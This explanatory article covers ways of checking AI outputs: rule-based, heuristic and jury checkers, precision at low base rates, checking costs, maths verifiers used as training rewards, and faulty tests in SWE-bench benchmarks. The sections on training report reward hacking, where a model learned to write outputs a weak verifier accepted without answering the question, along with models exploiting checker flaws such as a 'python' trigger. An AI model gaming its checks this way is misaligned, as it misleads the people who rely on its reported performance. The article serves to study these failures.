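# Deterministic, heuristic and jury checks on AI outputs: cost, latency and false positives

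## Three ways to check an AI output, and how to measure a checker

Checking an AI output, such as the answer to a sum, a database query or a reply to a customer, means deciding whether it is good enough to use. A person can do this by reading it, but AI systems write text and code faster than people can read it. In *Agentic AI systems are doing more and more work* (Oreskovic, 2026), Gregor Stewart, an executive at the security firm SentinelOne, worries that companies end up with so much work to audit "that you can't truly be accountable". Another executive in the article, Elena Kvochko of Trustguard AI, recommends having one AI system edit another's work, though this is usually not the cheapest way to automate checking.

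Checks on AI outputs fall into three groups. An online shop whose AI assistant answers customers and can issue refunds can illustrate all three.

A *deterministic check* is a program that applies a fixed rule and always returns the same pass or fail for the same input. If a shop caps refunds at $100, a few lines of code can read the amount from the refund log and fail any refund above the cap. Unit tests (short programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with the expected one) and answer keys are also deterministic checks. These checks need either a rule that can be written down exactly or a reference answer, and many things people want from an AI output have neither.

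A *heuristic check* estimates whether an output is wrong. It can be a classifier, a statistical model that learns from labelled examples of good and bad outputs and then scores new ones, as a spam filter does. A classifier misfires when new outputs look unlike those examples. A heuristic check can also be a lookup. When the assistant promises a customer a 60-day guarantee, a program can search the shop's policy pages for it and raise a flag if it finds nothing. This check misfires when the policy pages have gaps.

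A *jury*, or panel, is a group of language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) that give separate verdicts, which are combined by a voting rule. For example, three models might read the assistant's reply and vote on whether it explains the refund clearly. A single model doing this is called a *judge*. In another version, the jurors solve the task themselves and the program compares their answers. Both versions require access to several models and a voting rule. If the rule requires a unanimous vote to approve a reply, adding jurors reduces the number of both bad and good replies that get through, because any juror can reject a reply.

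### Repeatable does not mean correct

Calling a check "deterministic" means only that it is repeatable. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of how well models make cancer-treatment decisions, used a fixed scoring program for this repeatability. Running the scorer again on the same outputs gives bit-identical verdicts, and a clinician who disagrees with a verdict can trace it to a particular field or threshold. A model judge is less repeatable. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) set its judge's randomness to zero where possible, but still could not guarantee identical results because of factors on the provider's side.

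But a wrong rule goes wrong every time. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a benchmark on which the company's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. A researcher then found that the grader was penalising "96.12" where the key held "96.124991…", along with ambiguous instructions and tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with less restrictive software around the model, the score was 95%. (The rounding rule accounts for only part of that jump, and Anthropic gives no breakdown.)

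Fixed rules can also accept wrong answers. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite an audit of mathematics checkers in which one setup accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. The setup presumably allowed a tolerance of one part in ten thousand. Running the checker again would not reveal the error, because it would accept the same answers each time.

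A repeatable error can do more damage than a random one. Developers often train models by rewarding answers that a checker passes. Gupta and Joshi found that random checker mistakes mostly slow learning. If a mistake depends on something in the answer, however, the model can learn to trigger it. In one controlled experiment from their survey, the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the trigger "python". The model trained with it solved 0.6% of the tasks on the first try, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a clean checker.

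### False alarms and false accepts

An output is either acceptable or not, and the checker either passes it or flags it, which makes four outcomes.

| | Checker passes it | Checker flags it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable output | Correct pass | False alarm |
| Unacceptable output | False accept | Correct flag |

Three rates follow from the table. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of acceptable outputs that the checker flags. The *detection rate* is the share of unacceptable outputs that it flags, and the *false-accept rate* is the share of unacceptable outputs that it misses. A checker that detects 90% of bad outputs therefore has a false-accept rate of 10%.

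Research papers mostly write "false positive" instead of "false alarm" or "false accept". The term is confusing because "positive" means whatever the checker is looking for, so a low false-positive rate can mean few false alarms in one paper and few false accepts in another. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests tools that look for invented references in scientific papers, so its false positive is a genuine reference that a tool flags, a false alarm. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) tests juries that look for correct database queries, so its false positive is a wrong query that the jury approves, a false accept. Work on training models tends to follow the second usage. For example, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines false positives as incorrect answers that the checker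 accepts.

The third usage of "false-positive rate" is the easiest to misread. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests AI systems that look for errors in scientific papers. It takes the flags on clean papers that a panel judges clearly false and divides them by all flags on those papers. With GPT-5.5, a more structured prompt reduced the false flags on machine-learning papers from 12 to 9, but the rate rose from about 9% to 13% because the total number of flags fell from 131 to 69.

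"False alarm" and "false accept" avoid all of this, since each names the mistake and leaves no doubt about who suffers from it.

### Why most flags can be wrong

The false-alarm rate is calculated only from acceptable outputs, and the detection rate only from unacceptable ones. The probability that a flagged output is unacceptable is a separate measure, the *precision of flags*, which is the share of flagged outputs that are unacceptable. It depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of all outputs, flagged or not, that are unacceptable.

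Suppose a checker reviews 10,000 outputs, of which 2% are bad. It flags 90% of the bad outputs and 5% of the good ones. That is 180 of the 200 bad outputs and 490 of the 9,800 good ones, for a total of 670 flags. Only 27% of those flags are correct, even though the checker's detection and false-alarm rates both look respectable.

With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is

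$$\text{precision of flags} = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

When bad outputs are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of correct flags far more than improving detection does. If the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 1%, the checker flags 98 good outputs instead of 490, and 180 of its 278 flags are correct, or 65%. If it instead caught every bad output but kept the 5% false-alarm rate, 200 of its 690 flags would be correct, or 29%.

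Summary scores can hide this. Researchers often report Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that flags at random. In the example, J rises from 0.85 to 0.89 while the precision of flags more than doubles.

Of the 9,330 outputs that the original checker passes, 20 are bad. That is 0.2%, down from 2% before checking. The checker therefore works well as a filter, even though a single flag is weak evidence that an output is bad.

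Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, uses detectors of AI-written essays to show how precision depends on the base rate. If 1% of 10,000 essays come from an AI, a detector with 95% detection and 5% false alarms is right on 95 of its 590 flags, or 16%. If half the essays come from an AI, 95% of its flags are correct. Test collections often contain about as many bad items as good ones, so precision measured on them can be far higher than in ordinary use. Combining several checkers does not always help. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of AI-generated images, one detector alone would reach 57% precision at a base rate of 1%, while an ensemble would reach only 13% because it raised false alarms more than nine times as often.

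Could one simply tune the false alarms away? For a heuristic check, up to a point: raise the score at which it flags, and false alarms fall, but detection falls too. Schnell sets out the limit. Suppose good and bad texts are equally common, and suppose an ideal classifier knows exactly how probable every text is under each source. Its lowest possible average error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - TV)$$

where *TV*, the total variation, measures how far apart the two sources are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no text could come from both). If the sources overlap by 20%, TV is 0.8 and no classifier can get below 10% error on that evidence. Better algorithms only approach the limit. Getting past it takes more information, such as a longer text or an outside source to consult.

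### What a check costs, and how long it takes

A jury costs the sum of its members' fees. Its latency is the sum of their latencies if the program calls them one after another, or that of the slowest member if it calls them in parallel.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports fees and delays for a range of models giving short verdicts without written reasons. GPT-6 Astra cost $12.18 per thousand verdicts, Claude Sonnet 5 $5.89 and Gemini 3.1 Pro $5.04. A jury of those three would cost about $23 per thousand outputs, or 2.3 cents each. Their median delays were 1.89, 2.28 and 3.14 seconds, so the jury would take around 7 seconds in sequence. In parallel it would take a little over 3 seconds, because any of the three may be slower than usual. If their delays are independent, there is about a 14% chance that at least one model's delay falls in the slowest 5% for that model.

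Adding jurors raises cost faster than it adds information. When models make *correlated errors*, meaning they go wrong on the same items, a large panel can provide only as much information as a few independent voters. That equivalent number of independent voters is the panel's *effective votes*.

A *cascade* tries to avoid paying for the jury every time. A cheap check looks at every output, and only the cases that it leaves uncertain go on to something dearer. If the cheap check costs *c*₁, the dear one *c*₂, and the cascade escalates a share *e* of outputs, the average cost is

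$$c_1 + e\,c_2$$

If the first check costs 0.1 cent, a jury costs 3 cents and 10% of outputs go to the jury, the average cost per output is 0.1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.4 cent. Checking ten thousand outputs then costs $40, instead of $300 if they all went to the jury. The average delay can be calculated the same way, but it is misleading because nine in ten users wait only for the first check, while the tenth also waits for the jury.

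The formula works if *c*₂ is the average cost of the *escalated* cases, which tend to be harder and can cost more. Li and colleagues put a very cheap judge called JEV in front of GPT-6 and accepted JEV's verdict whenever JEV gave it a probability of at least 0.9. On 4,850 items, the cascade escalated 23% and scored 90.2%, against 90.0% for GPT-6 alone. If the escalated items had cost the same as the average item, the cascade would have cost about 24% as much as GPT-6 alone. It cost 33% as much, so an escalated item cost roughly 40% more than a typical one.

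That result also comes from a threshold that the researchers evaluated after the fact. Their live test is a better guide to what can happen. For it, they used two harder workloads and set the thresholds beforehand on 100 labelled items for each. The cascade again matched GPT-6's accuracy but escalated 74% of cases. It saved about a quarter of the fee and almost no time, with a median of 1.87 seconds against 1.91 for GPT-6.

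A cascade also can't correct the first check's confident errors, because those never reach the jury. The confidence required to skip the jury should depend on the cost of an error. If a wrong verdict costs $1, escalation costs 3 cents, and the jury can be trusted to be right, escalation saves money on average whenever the first check has more than a 3% chance of being wrong.

### The costs outside the computing bill

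So far these are costs that a computing provider would invoice. They are often the small ones.

The cost of a checker includes paying someone to review its flags. Suppose the checker with 5% false alarms is the 0.4-cent cascade, and a reviewer costs $2 per flag (five minutes at $24 an hour). For the 10,000 outputs, computing costs $40 and reviewing 670 flags costs $1,340. With false alarms at 1%, there are 278 flags, which cost $556 to review. The saving of $784 would justify spending nearly 8 cents more per output on a checker with fewer false alarms, which is over twice the price of the jury. These numbers are invented, but Kim and colleagues also conclude, from real reference checkers, that low computing costs do not make a checker cheap to use when a person has to examine every flag.

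The 20 bad outputs that get through in the example cost another $2,000 if each does $100 of harm, which is more than the computing and the review together, but they hardly matter at $1 each. Ullah and Serwadda chose a unanimous jury because they judged false accepts to be the worse error in their setting. A wrong query can silently corrupt an analysis, while a good query that the jury rejects only goes to a human reviewer. False flags are more serious in reference checking, where a flag amounts to an accusation against a named author. Neither error is worse in every setting, so a checker tuned for one of these jobs may be quite wrong for the other.

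The effects of a check also depend on when it runs. If a check can block an output, the user has to wait for it, and a false alarm withholds good work. A check made afterwards runs over stored records, so a three-second delay no longer matters and the operator can check only a sample. A 3-cent jury on one output in twenty costs 0.15 cent per output overall. The drawback is that a bad reply has already reached a customer, or a bad refund has already left the account. Anthropic lists this among the drawbacks of monitoring live systems, along with the lack of correct answers to grade against. Answer keys are available in training and in tests before launch, but rarely when a customer asks something new. The deterministic checks that can block an output in live use are therefore mostly rules that need no answer key, such as the cap on refunds.

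### The usual advice

The standard advice among practitioners is to run deterministic checks first and use models only where the question calls for interpretation. Anthropic gives this advice in almost the same words and adds human graders as a check on both. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) bases the choice on the form of the output, with fixed format checks for structured data and code, citation tests where the system retrieves documents, and human graders or a model judge for open-ended prose. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) applies the standard advice. A program first checks each conversation for hard failures, and five model judges then score qualities such as communication. A conversation with a hard failure cannot pass, whatever the judges' scores.

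The advice is hard to fault on price and repeatability. But it also depends on an assumption, usually unstated, that a fixed rule makes fewer or less harmful mistakes than a model would. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the direction of a checker's errors depends more on what it tests and who built it than on the family it belongs to. If so, we can predict little from knowing that a checker is deterministic, and the assumption has to be tested case by case. It should hold most easily in mathematics, where a question usually has one right answer that somebody has written down.

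## Checking mathematics answers against a key

A program that checks mathematics answers compares the final result with an answer key and ignores the working, so a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning passes.

1. *Extraction.* The prompt tells the model to put its final answer in a marked box, and the program takes the contents of the last box.
2. *Normalisation.* The program removes differences that carry no meaning, such as extra spaces or two formatting commands that print the same fraction.
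3. *Comparison.* If the two strings are now identical, the answer passes. Otherwise the program may read both as numbers and compare their values, or read both as algebra, subtract one from the other and see whether the difference simplifies to zero.

Suppose the key is 2^(−2/3) and the model writes 1/∛4. Both expressions equal about 0.63, so a checker that computes values accepts the answer, but one that only matches strings rejects it. If the key is the interval (−∞, −5) and the model writes *k* < −5, both describe the same numbers, but a program that reads one as an interval and the other as an inequality will reject the answer unless it has a rule for converting between them. Both pairs come from a catalogue of such mismatches that Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) compiled in *TinyV*. The most common cause they found was ordinary language. For example, one key was "any odd number of participants"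 and the model answered "odd", which a checker can't match using algebra.

Looser rules fix only some mismatches, because whether two answers match can depend on the question. "1, 3" and "3, 1" are the same answer if the question asks for the roots of an equation, but different answers if it asks for a point on a graph. The catalogue also counts 85.71 as correct where the key has 600/7, but a teacher who had asked for the exact value would mark it wrong, so some of the measured false alarms depend on marking conventions.

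A checker's settings also matter a good deal. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that ran four configurations of common mathematics checkers on the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the key. One configuration accepted 95.2% of them and another only 53.8%. Changing the settings is probably the cheapest fix, since it adds nothing to the cost of a check.

### Why training needs a cheap checker

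These programs are used mostly in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training program makes rewarded attempts more likely. In a common version, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes several answers to each question. An answer gets a reward of 1 if the checker passes it and 0 if not. The training program compares each reward with the average for that question, so the model learns nothing from a question if all its answers get the same reward.

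Xu and colleagues trained on 5,000 questions with 8 answers to each and went through the set 12 times, which made 480,000 answers to check. A model judge would add nearly $6,000 to the run at the $12.18 per thousand verdicts that Li and colleagues report for GPT-6 Astra, while a rule costs almost nothing.

A false alarm in training denies the model a reward for a correct answer, though it takes up no reviewer's time. The damage is worst on hard questions, where perhaps one answer in eight is right and a single false alarm makes every answer to the question look wrong. Xu and colleagues had two larger models re-examine the answers that the rule had rejected. Early in training, the rule rejected every answer to 50% of the questions, but only about 35% of the questions had no correct answer.

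### How often the rules reject right answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured false alarms in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training sets, collected two model answers to each question, and had GPT-4o label the 8,000 answers by comparing them with the key. To test GPT-4o's labels, two people labelled 1,000 examples, and the agreement was close (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

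They then ran three widely used rule-based checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers also rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and as many as 22% on Skywork-OR1, one of the harder sets. The paper calls these rejections false negatives and reports them as recall of 86% and 78%. Gupta and Joshi give the same study's average as 7% to 14%, presumably because the three checkers differ. On general science questions, one checker rejected more than half of the correct answers.

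False alarms were also more common with better models. A weak model mostly gets easy questions right, and those tend to have short answers. A stronger model also solves questions whose answers are long expressions or sets of conditions, which the rules are more likely to misread. The same should happen as one model improves during training, but the evidence for that is thinner because Huang and colleagues compared different models. Xu and colleagues did follow models through training, and the share of questions with at least one false alarm rose to about half, though this was a running total that could only rise. A model can also adapt to its checker, and Gupta and Joshi mention one that began answering in Chinese because the checker rejected English.

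In Xu and colleagues' best-known result, 38.5% of the 226,000 answers that a rule had rejected were correct. This differs from the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct answers that are rejected. The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, although the paper's abstract words it as a share of all answers. It therefore depends on the base rate, or how often the model is right, just as the precision of flags does. For example, if a checker rejects 14% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, 36% of the answers it rejects are correct when the model is right 80% of the time, but only 9% are when the model is right 40% of the time.

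### What errors do to the reward

Let *p* be the false-accept rate and *q* the false-alarm rate, and suppose the errors are random, so that they depend only on whether an answer is right. A right answer then earns 1 − *q* on average, and a wrong answer earns *p*. The gap between them is

$$(1-q) - p = 1 - p - q$$

Cai and colleagues derive this result, which equals Youden's J, for training. With *p* = 0.02 and *q* = 0.20, a right answer scores 0.80 on average and a wrong one 0.02, a gap of 0.78.

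Because GRPO compares answers with each other, only the gap matters. A gap of 0.78 moves the model in the right direction about four-fifths as strongly as a perfect checker would, so the model needs roughly 1.3 times as many samples to make the same progress. These figures are approximate because GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards. If the gap is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, the model learns to give wrong answers.

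Experiments suggest that it matters which of the two errors is larger, although under the formula it would not. Gupta and Joshi report a test on coding tasks in which the gap was 0.3 in both conditions. The model scored 16.0 when most errors were false alarms and 14.6 when most were false accepts, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

The larger problem is that real checkers do not make random errors. A 20% false-alarm rate could mean that the checker rejects every right answer to a fifth of the questions, because their keys have an awkward form, and no right answers to the rest. The gap still averages 0.78, but it is 0.98 on most questions and −0.02 on the others, so the model learns most questions at nearly full speed and the others not at all. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between rule failures among eight answers to the same question. This suggests that errors cluster by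 question, although the difficulty of the question may explain part of the correlation.

Systematic false accepts are more dangerous, as the experiment with the "python" trigger showed. An average false-accept rate of 2% can include a type of wrong output that the checker accepts every time. That output gets a reward of 1, compared with 0.80 for a right answer, so training favours it once the model produces it. The 2% was measured on the model's earlier outputs, so it doesn't limit how often the checker will accept wrong ones later. The model did not exploit another flaw in the "python" experiments that worked only half the time, as one would expect if exploiting it brought less reward than answering correctly.

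Cai and colleagues express what the formula omits as a covariance between the checker's mistakes and the features of an answer that training can change. They also tested a checker whose errors depended on format. It accepted 20% of wrong answers, and it rejected 5% of right answers in ordinary formats but 45% in unusual ones. The gap was positive for both kinds of format (0.75 and 0.35), so the formula predicts slower learning, but the model's average score on six benchmarks fell from 20.3 before training to 17.6 after.

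### When a model does the checking

A language model can recognise that "odd" and "any odd number of participants" mean the same thing, so it might replace the rules. Huang and colleagues tried a *hybrid verifier*, which applies the rule first and has a small model check only the answers the rule rejects. This is a cascade, except that it never rechecks accepted answers. In their tests, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.0 on six mathematics benchmarks before training, 55.0 after training with the rule alone, and 57.3 after training with the hybrid, which took 25.7% more training time.

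They then fine-tuned the small model for checking. On a fixed set of answers that the rule had rejected, it found 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But it was worse as a source of rewards. The best score was 55.6, hardly better than the rule's. After about 450 training steps the rewards rose sharply, while GPT-4o's separate scoring of a sample of the same answers showed true performance falling. The model in training had learned to write outputs that the small model accepted although they did not answer the question, which researchers call *reward hacking*, and its accuracy collapsed.

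Huang and colleagues tested how widespread the weakness was by giving a range of verifiers 13 kinds of bogus answer to 471 questions. The worst verifier accepted one kind 77.9% of the time. Size helped but wasn't a reliable defence. On average, a general model with 72 billion parameters accepted 1.2% of the bogus answers, and a mathematics-specialised model of the same size accepted 12.0%. The small model was easy to fool even before fine-tuning, yet nothing went wrong in the training run that used it. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model in training was too weak to find the flaws. If so, a clean run is little evidence that the verifier is safe to use with a stronger model.

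*Discriminative* verifiers, which give a verdict directly, did much better than *generative* ones, which first write out some text, often a chain of reasoning. The two discriminative verifiers in the test, both from a family called xVerify, accepted at most 1.1% of any of the six representative kinds of bogus answer. A generative verifier that was more accurate on ordinary answers accepted up to 28.5%. Huang and colleagues then used the larger xVerify model in training, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout, with no collapse.

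They offer two explanations. A discriminative verifier writes no intermediate text that a bogus answer could influence, and its training focuses on separating right answers from wrong ones. The second may matter more. Gupta and Joshi describe another study in which a judge with a yes-or-no verdict led 5 of 10 training runs to collapse, so the short format is probably not enough by itself. The evidence for discriminative verifiers is encouraging, but it comes from one family of models and one training experiment.

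### Two ways to recover rejected answers

TinyV, the verifier in Xu and colleagues' paper of the same name, is a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 159,000 examples, half correct answers and half wrong, to output true or false directly. Like the small model in the hybrid, it checks only the answers that the rule has rejected. It adds 6% to the cost of training.

With TinyV, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 54.5% on four benchmarks, compared with 51.8% for the rule alone. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 60.0%, compared with 57.2%. Most of the gain comes from one benchmark, which Xu and colleagues built from questions whose answers are hard to check. Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.7% on it with TinyV, up from 58.6%. On the other three benchmarks, its average rose by only 0.2 points, and that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 1.6. The rule was also known to raise false alarms on the training questions, so the gain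 would probably be smaller with a typical training set. However, a rule-based checker graded the other three benchmarks, and it may have missed some of the improvement by marking correct answers wrong.

A second check like this can only turn rejections into passes, so it lowers false alarms and raises false accepts. For the rule with *p* = 0.02 and *q* = 0.20, a second check that passes 60% of the wrongly rejected answers lowers *q* to 0.08. If it also passes 2% of the wrong answers it checks, *p* rises to about 0.04 and the gap widens from 0.78 to 0.88. But if it passes more than about 12% of the wrong answers, the gap is narrower than without the second check. Gupta and Joshi note that Xu and colleagues do not report this rate for TinyV.

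Cai and colleagues use TinyV more sparingly, in a scheme they call appeals. The rule scores every answer, and a random tenth of its rejections go to TinyV. Suppose the rule accepts 400 answers out of 1,000 and rejects 600. About 60 go to appeal. If TinyV overturns 10 of them, the program estimates that there were 100 false alarms in all, which is 20% of the 500 right answers. (It treats TinyV's verdicts as correct, so any wrong answer that TinyV passes inflates the estimate.)

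The program uses this estimate of *q* to weight the training update. An accepted answer gets the weight *q* and a rejected one *q* − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. A right answer, which the rule accepts four times in five, gets an average weight of zero. A wrong answer gets an average weight of −0.78 if *p* is 0.02. On average, the update therefore has no direct effect on right answers and makes wrong ones less likely. The calculation doesn't require an estimate of *p*.

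The table gives average scores on six benchmarks.

| Model in training | Before training | Rule only | Model judge only | Appeals | Appeals with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

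The model judge did worse than the rule every time, and it left the Llama model worse than before training. Appeals alone, which restore the reward when a rejection is overturned, also did worse than the rule for three of the four models, possibly because only a tenth of rejections go to appeal, so two identical correct answers can receive opposite rewards. Appeals with the weighting beat the rule by 1.4 to 2.4 points, and needed only 8,255 calls to TinyV for the smallest Qwen model.

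It is not obvious why the weighting helps. The gap between right and wrong answers is still 0.78, and under the random-error model, subtracting the same constant from every reward does not change the average direction of training. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this but say the constant matters in practice because batches are finite and GRPO limits the size of each update.

### How much noise is too much

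Gupta and Joshi, whose survey covers work up to September 2026, attribute the apparent contradiction between two papers' titles to the different kinds of noise the papers studied. *An imperfect verifier is good enough*, by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, flipped rewards at random. When it flipped whole groups of answers together, flip rates of up to 15% lowered scores by less than 2 points. *Noisy data is destructive to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, by Zhu and Kang, replaced correct keys with the model's own wrong answers, which lowered scores by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

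This distinction does not explain all the results. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, leaving a gap of only 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a standard benchmark, compared with 75.9% for clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, although the gap was then 0.4 and the formula predicts slow learning at worst. The effect also depends on what is flipped, since Plesner and colleagues found that flipping 10% of individual answers lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, more than flipping 15% of whole groups did. Some studies recommend choosing a checker that avoids false accepts above all, while others recommend maximising 1 − *p* − *q*.

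Better checking also seems to improve training less than one would hope. xVerify is far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker on fixed sets of answers, but Gupta and Joshi report that it added only 0.8 points when it supplied the rewards in training. TinyV and the hybrid verifier added between 2 and 3 points.

All these numbers depend heavily on one family of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use a version of Qwen. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the MATH-500 benchmark when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 when trained with correct ones. Other model families gained little from random rewards or got worse. One explanation is that Qwen's training data already included the benchmark. When given the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, while a Llama model did so for 3.8%. Researchers still disagree about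 the cause, but a Qwen model's high score on an old benchmark is weak evidence that the checker used to train it worked well.

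## Checking AI-written code with tests, or with a unanimous jury

Two correct programs can have hardly a line in common, so comparing code with a reference text is of little use. Programmers run unit tests instead. Running them is mechanical, but somebody has to choose the inputs and the expected results. Badly chosen tests can reject correct code because they depend on details missing from the task description, or accept wrong code because they omit the inputs on which it fails.

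### How SWE-bench marks a patch

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Users of these projects report problems as *issues*, and programmers submit fixes as *pull requests*. Each task pairs an issue with the pull request that resolved it. Researchers call this human-written fix the *gold patch*.

The AI model gets the issue text and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. It writes a patch (a set of changes to the code), and a program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests.

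- *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed.
- *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after the fix, so a failure means that the patch has broken something else.

The patch solves the task only if every test in both groups passes. In one issue from the web framework Django, the login function queries the database even when there is no username. The gold patch adds two lines that make the function return early. A fail-to-pass test for this could call the function without a username and count the queries, while pass-to-pass tests confirm that ordinary logins still work. Any patch with the right behaviour would pass, even if its code differed from the gold patch.

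Test verdicts are repeatable only if the computing environment stays the same, because a correct patch can fail on a badly configured machine. In *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes running each of the benchmark's tasks in a sealed container with no network access and with the library versions that the task specifies. It still leaves out 16 of 500 tasks that do not run reliably on its machines, some because a test needs the network and others because the libraries clash. OpenAI reported GPT-5's score on 477 tasks.

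The 500 tasks come from a larger set in which some tests were so specific that they rejected correct fixes, and many issues were too vague to have one clear meaning. To remove such tasks, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers per task, and released the 500 that passed review as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

### Tests that reject correct patches

Eighteen months later OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. The auditors took the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they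 raised.

They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow and required a particular implementation. In 26, the tests were too wide and checked for behaviour that the issue had not requested. The other 7 had assorted faults.

A task from the code checker pylint has narrow tests. The task is to make a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints. The human fix happened to add a function named `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. A model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails at the import, before any test runs. A task from the mathematics library sympy has wide tests. Its pull request fixed three separate faults in one function, but the task description covers only the last. Models often fixed that fault and then failed the tests for the other two.

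The 59.4% figure is the share of faulty tasks among those audited, not in SWE-bench Verified as a whole. The auditors chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and tests that reject correct patches cause some of those failures, so faulty tasks were bound to be over-represented. If none of the other 362 tasks had a fault, the share for the whole benchmark would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4%. That is a minimum, and we can't tell from this audit how much higher the true share is.

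The figure isn't a false-alarm rate either, because the engineers counted tasks, not patches. The pylint tests, for example, accept every correct patch that happens to use the name `get_annotation` and reject every correct patch that uses another. A search among failures will also hardly ever find a test so weak that it passes wrong patches, because such a test makes the task look solved.

If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, which is close to the best score of the time. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged nearly impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce some gold patches or task descriptions from memory. False alarms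 therefore lower the scores of models that have not seen the answers, which gives an advantage to models that have.

Epoch AI once put SWE-bench Verified's error rate at 5–10%, or 25 to 50 tasks, and called it "relatively low". In September 2026 it rated the benchmark "Flawed". The rating is part of a programme of benchmark audits that Elliot Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, presents as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality.

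### The replacement had the same trouble

OpenAI had recommended that developers move to SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks. Its public part contains 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit. The best pass rate on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter used the task descriptions, the tests and the models' attempts to flag 286 tasks as possibly broken. In one review of these tasks, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or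 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Many of the faults are familiar, such as a hidden test that requires two spaces when the task asks for one, an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. "Broken" also covers tests that check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix passes. The agents put 4.1% of the benchmark in this group and the engineers 9.4%, the largest disagreement between the two reviews. Subtracting this group leaves 23–25% of tasks with overly strict tests or with incomplete or misleading descriptions. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent reviewer who audited the whole set similarly reports that 15–24% of tasks are unsolvable because of ambiguity or narrow tests.

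Clearly, not all broken tasks are impossible. A model that scores 80.3% has solved about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Weak tests can account for some of those passes. But even if the model passed every task with weak tests, it would still have passed 26 to 36 other broken tasks by meeting a requirement that the description left out or got wrong. It may have guessed the requirement from the surrounding code or seen the answer.

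All these percentages also depend on the filter. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that it did not flag, so the estimate could be low.

Ganhotra (2026) concludes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. Among other things, he wants publishers to list the hidden requirements that the tests assume and to report a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The second score would take almost no extra work, since publishers would only have to add up existing verdicts again.

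### Tests that accept wrong patches

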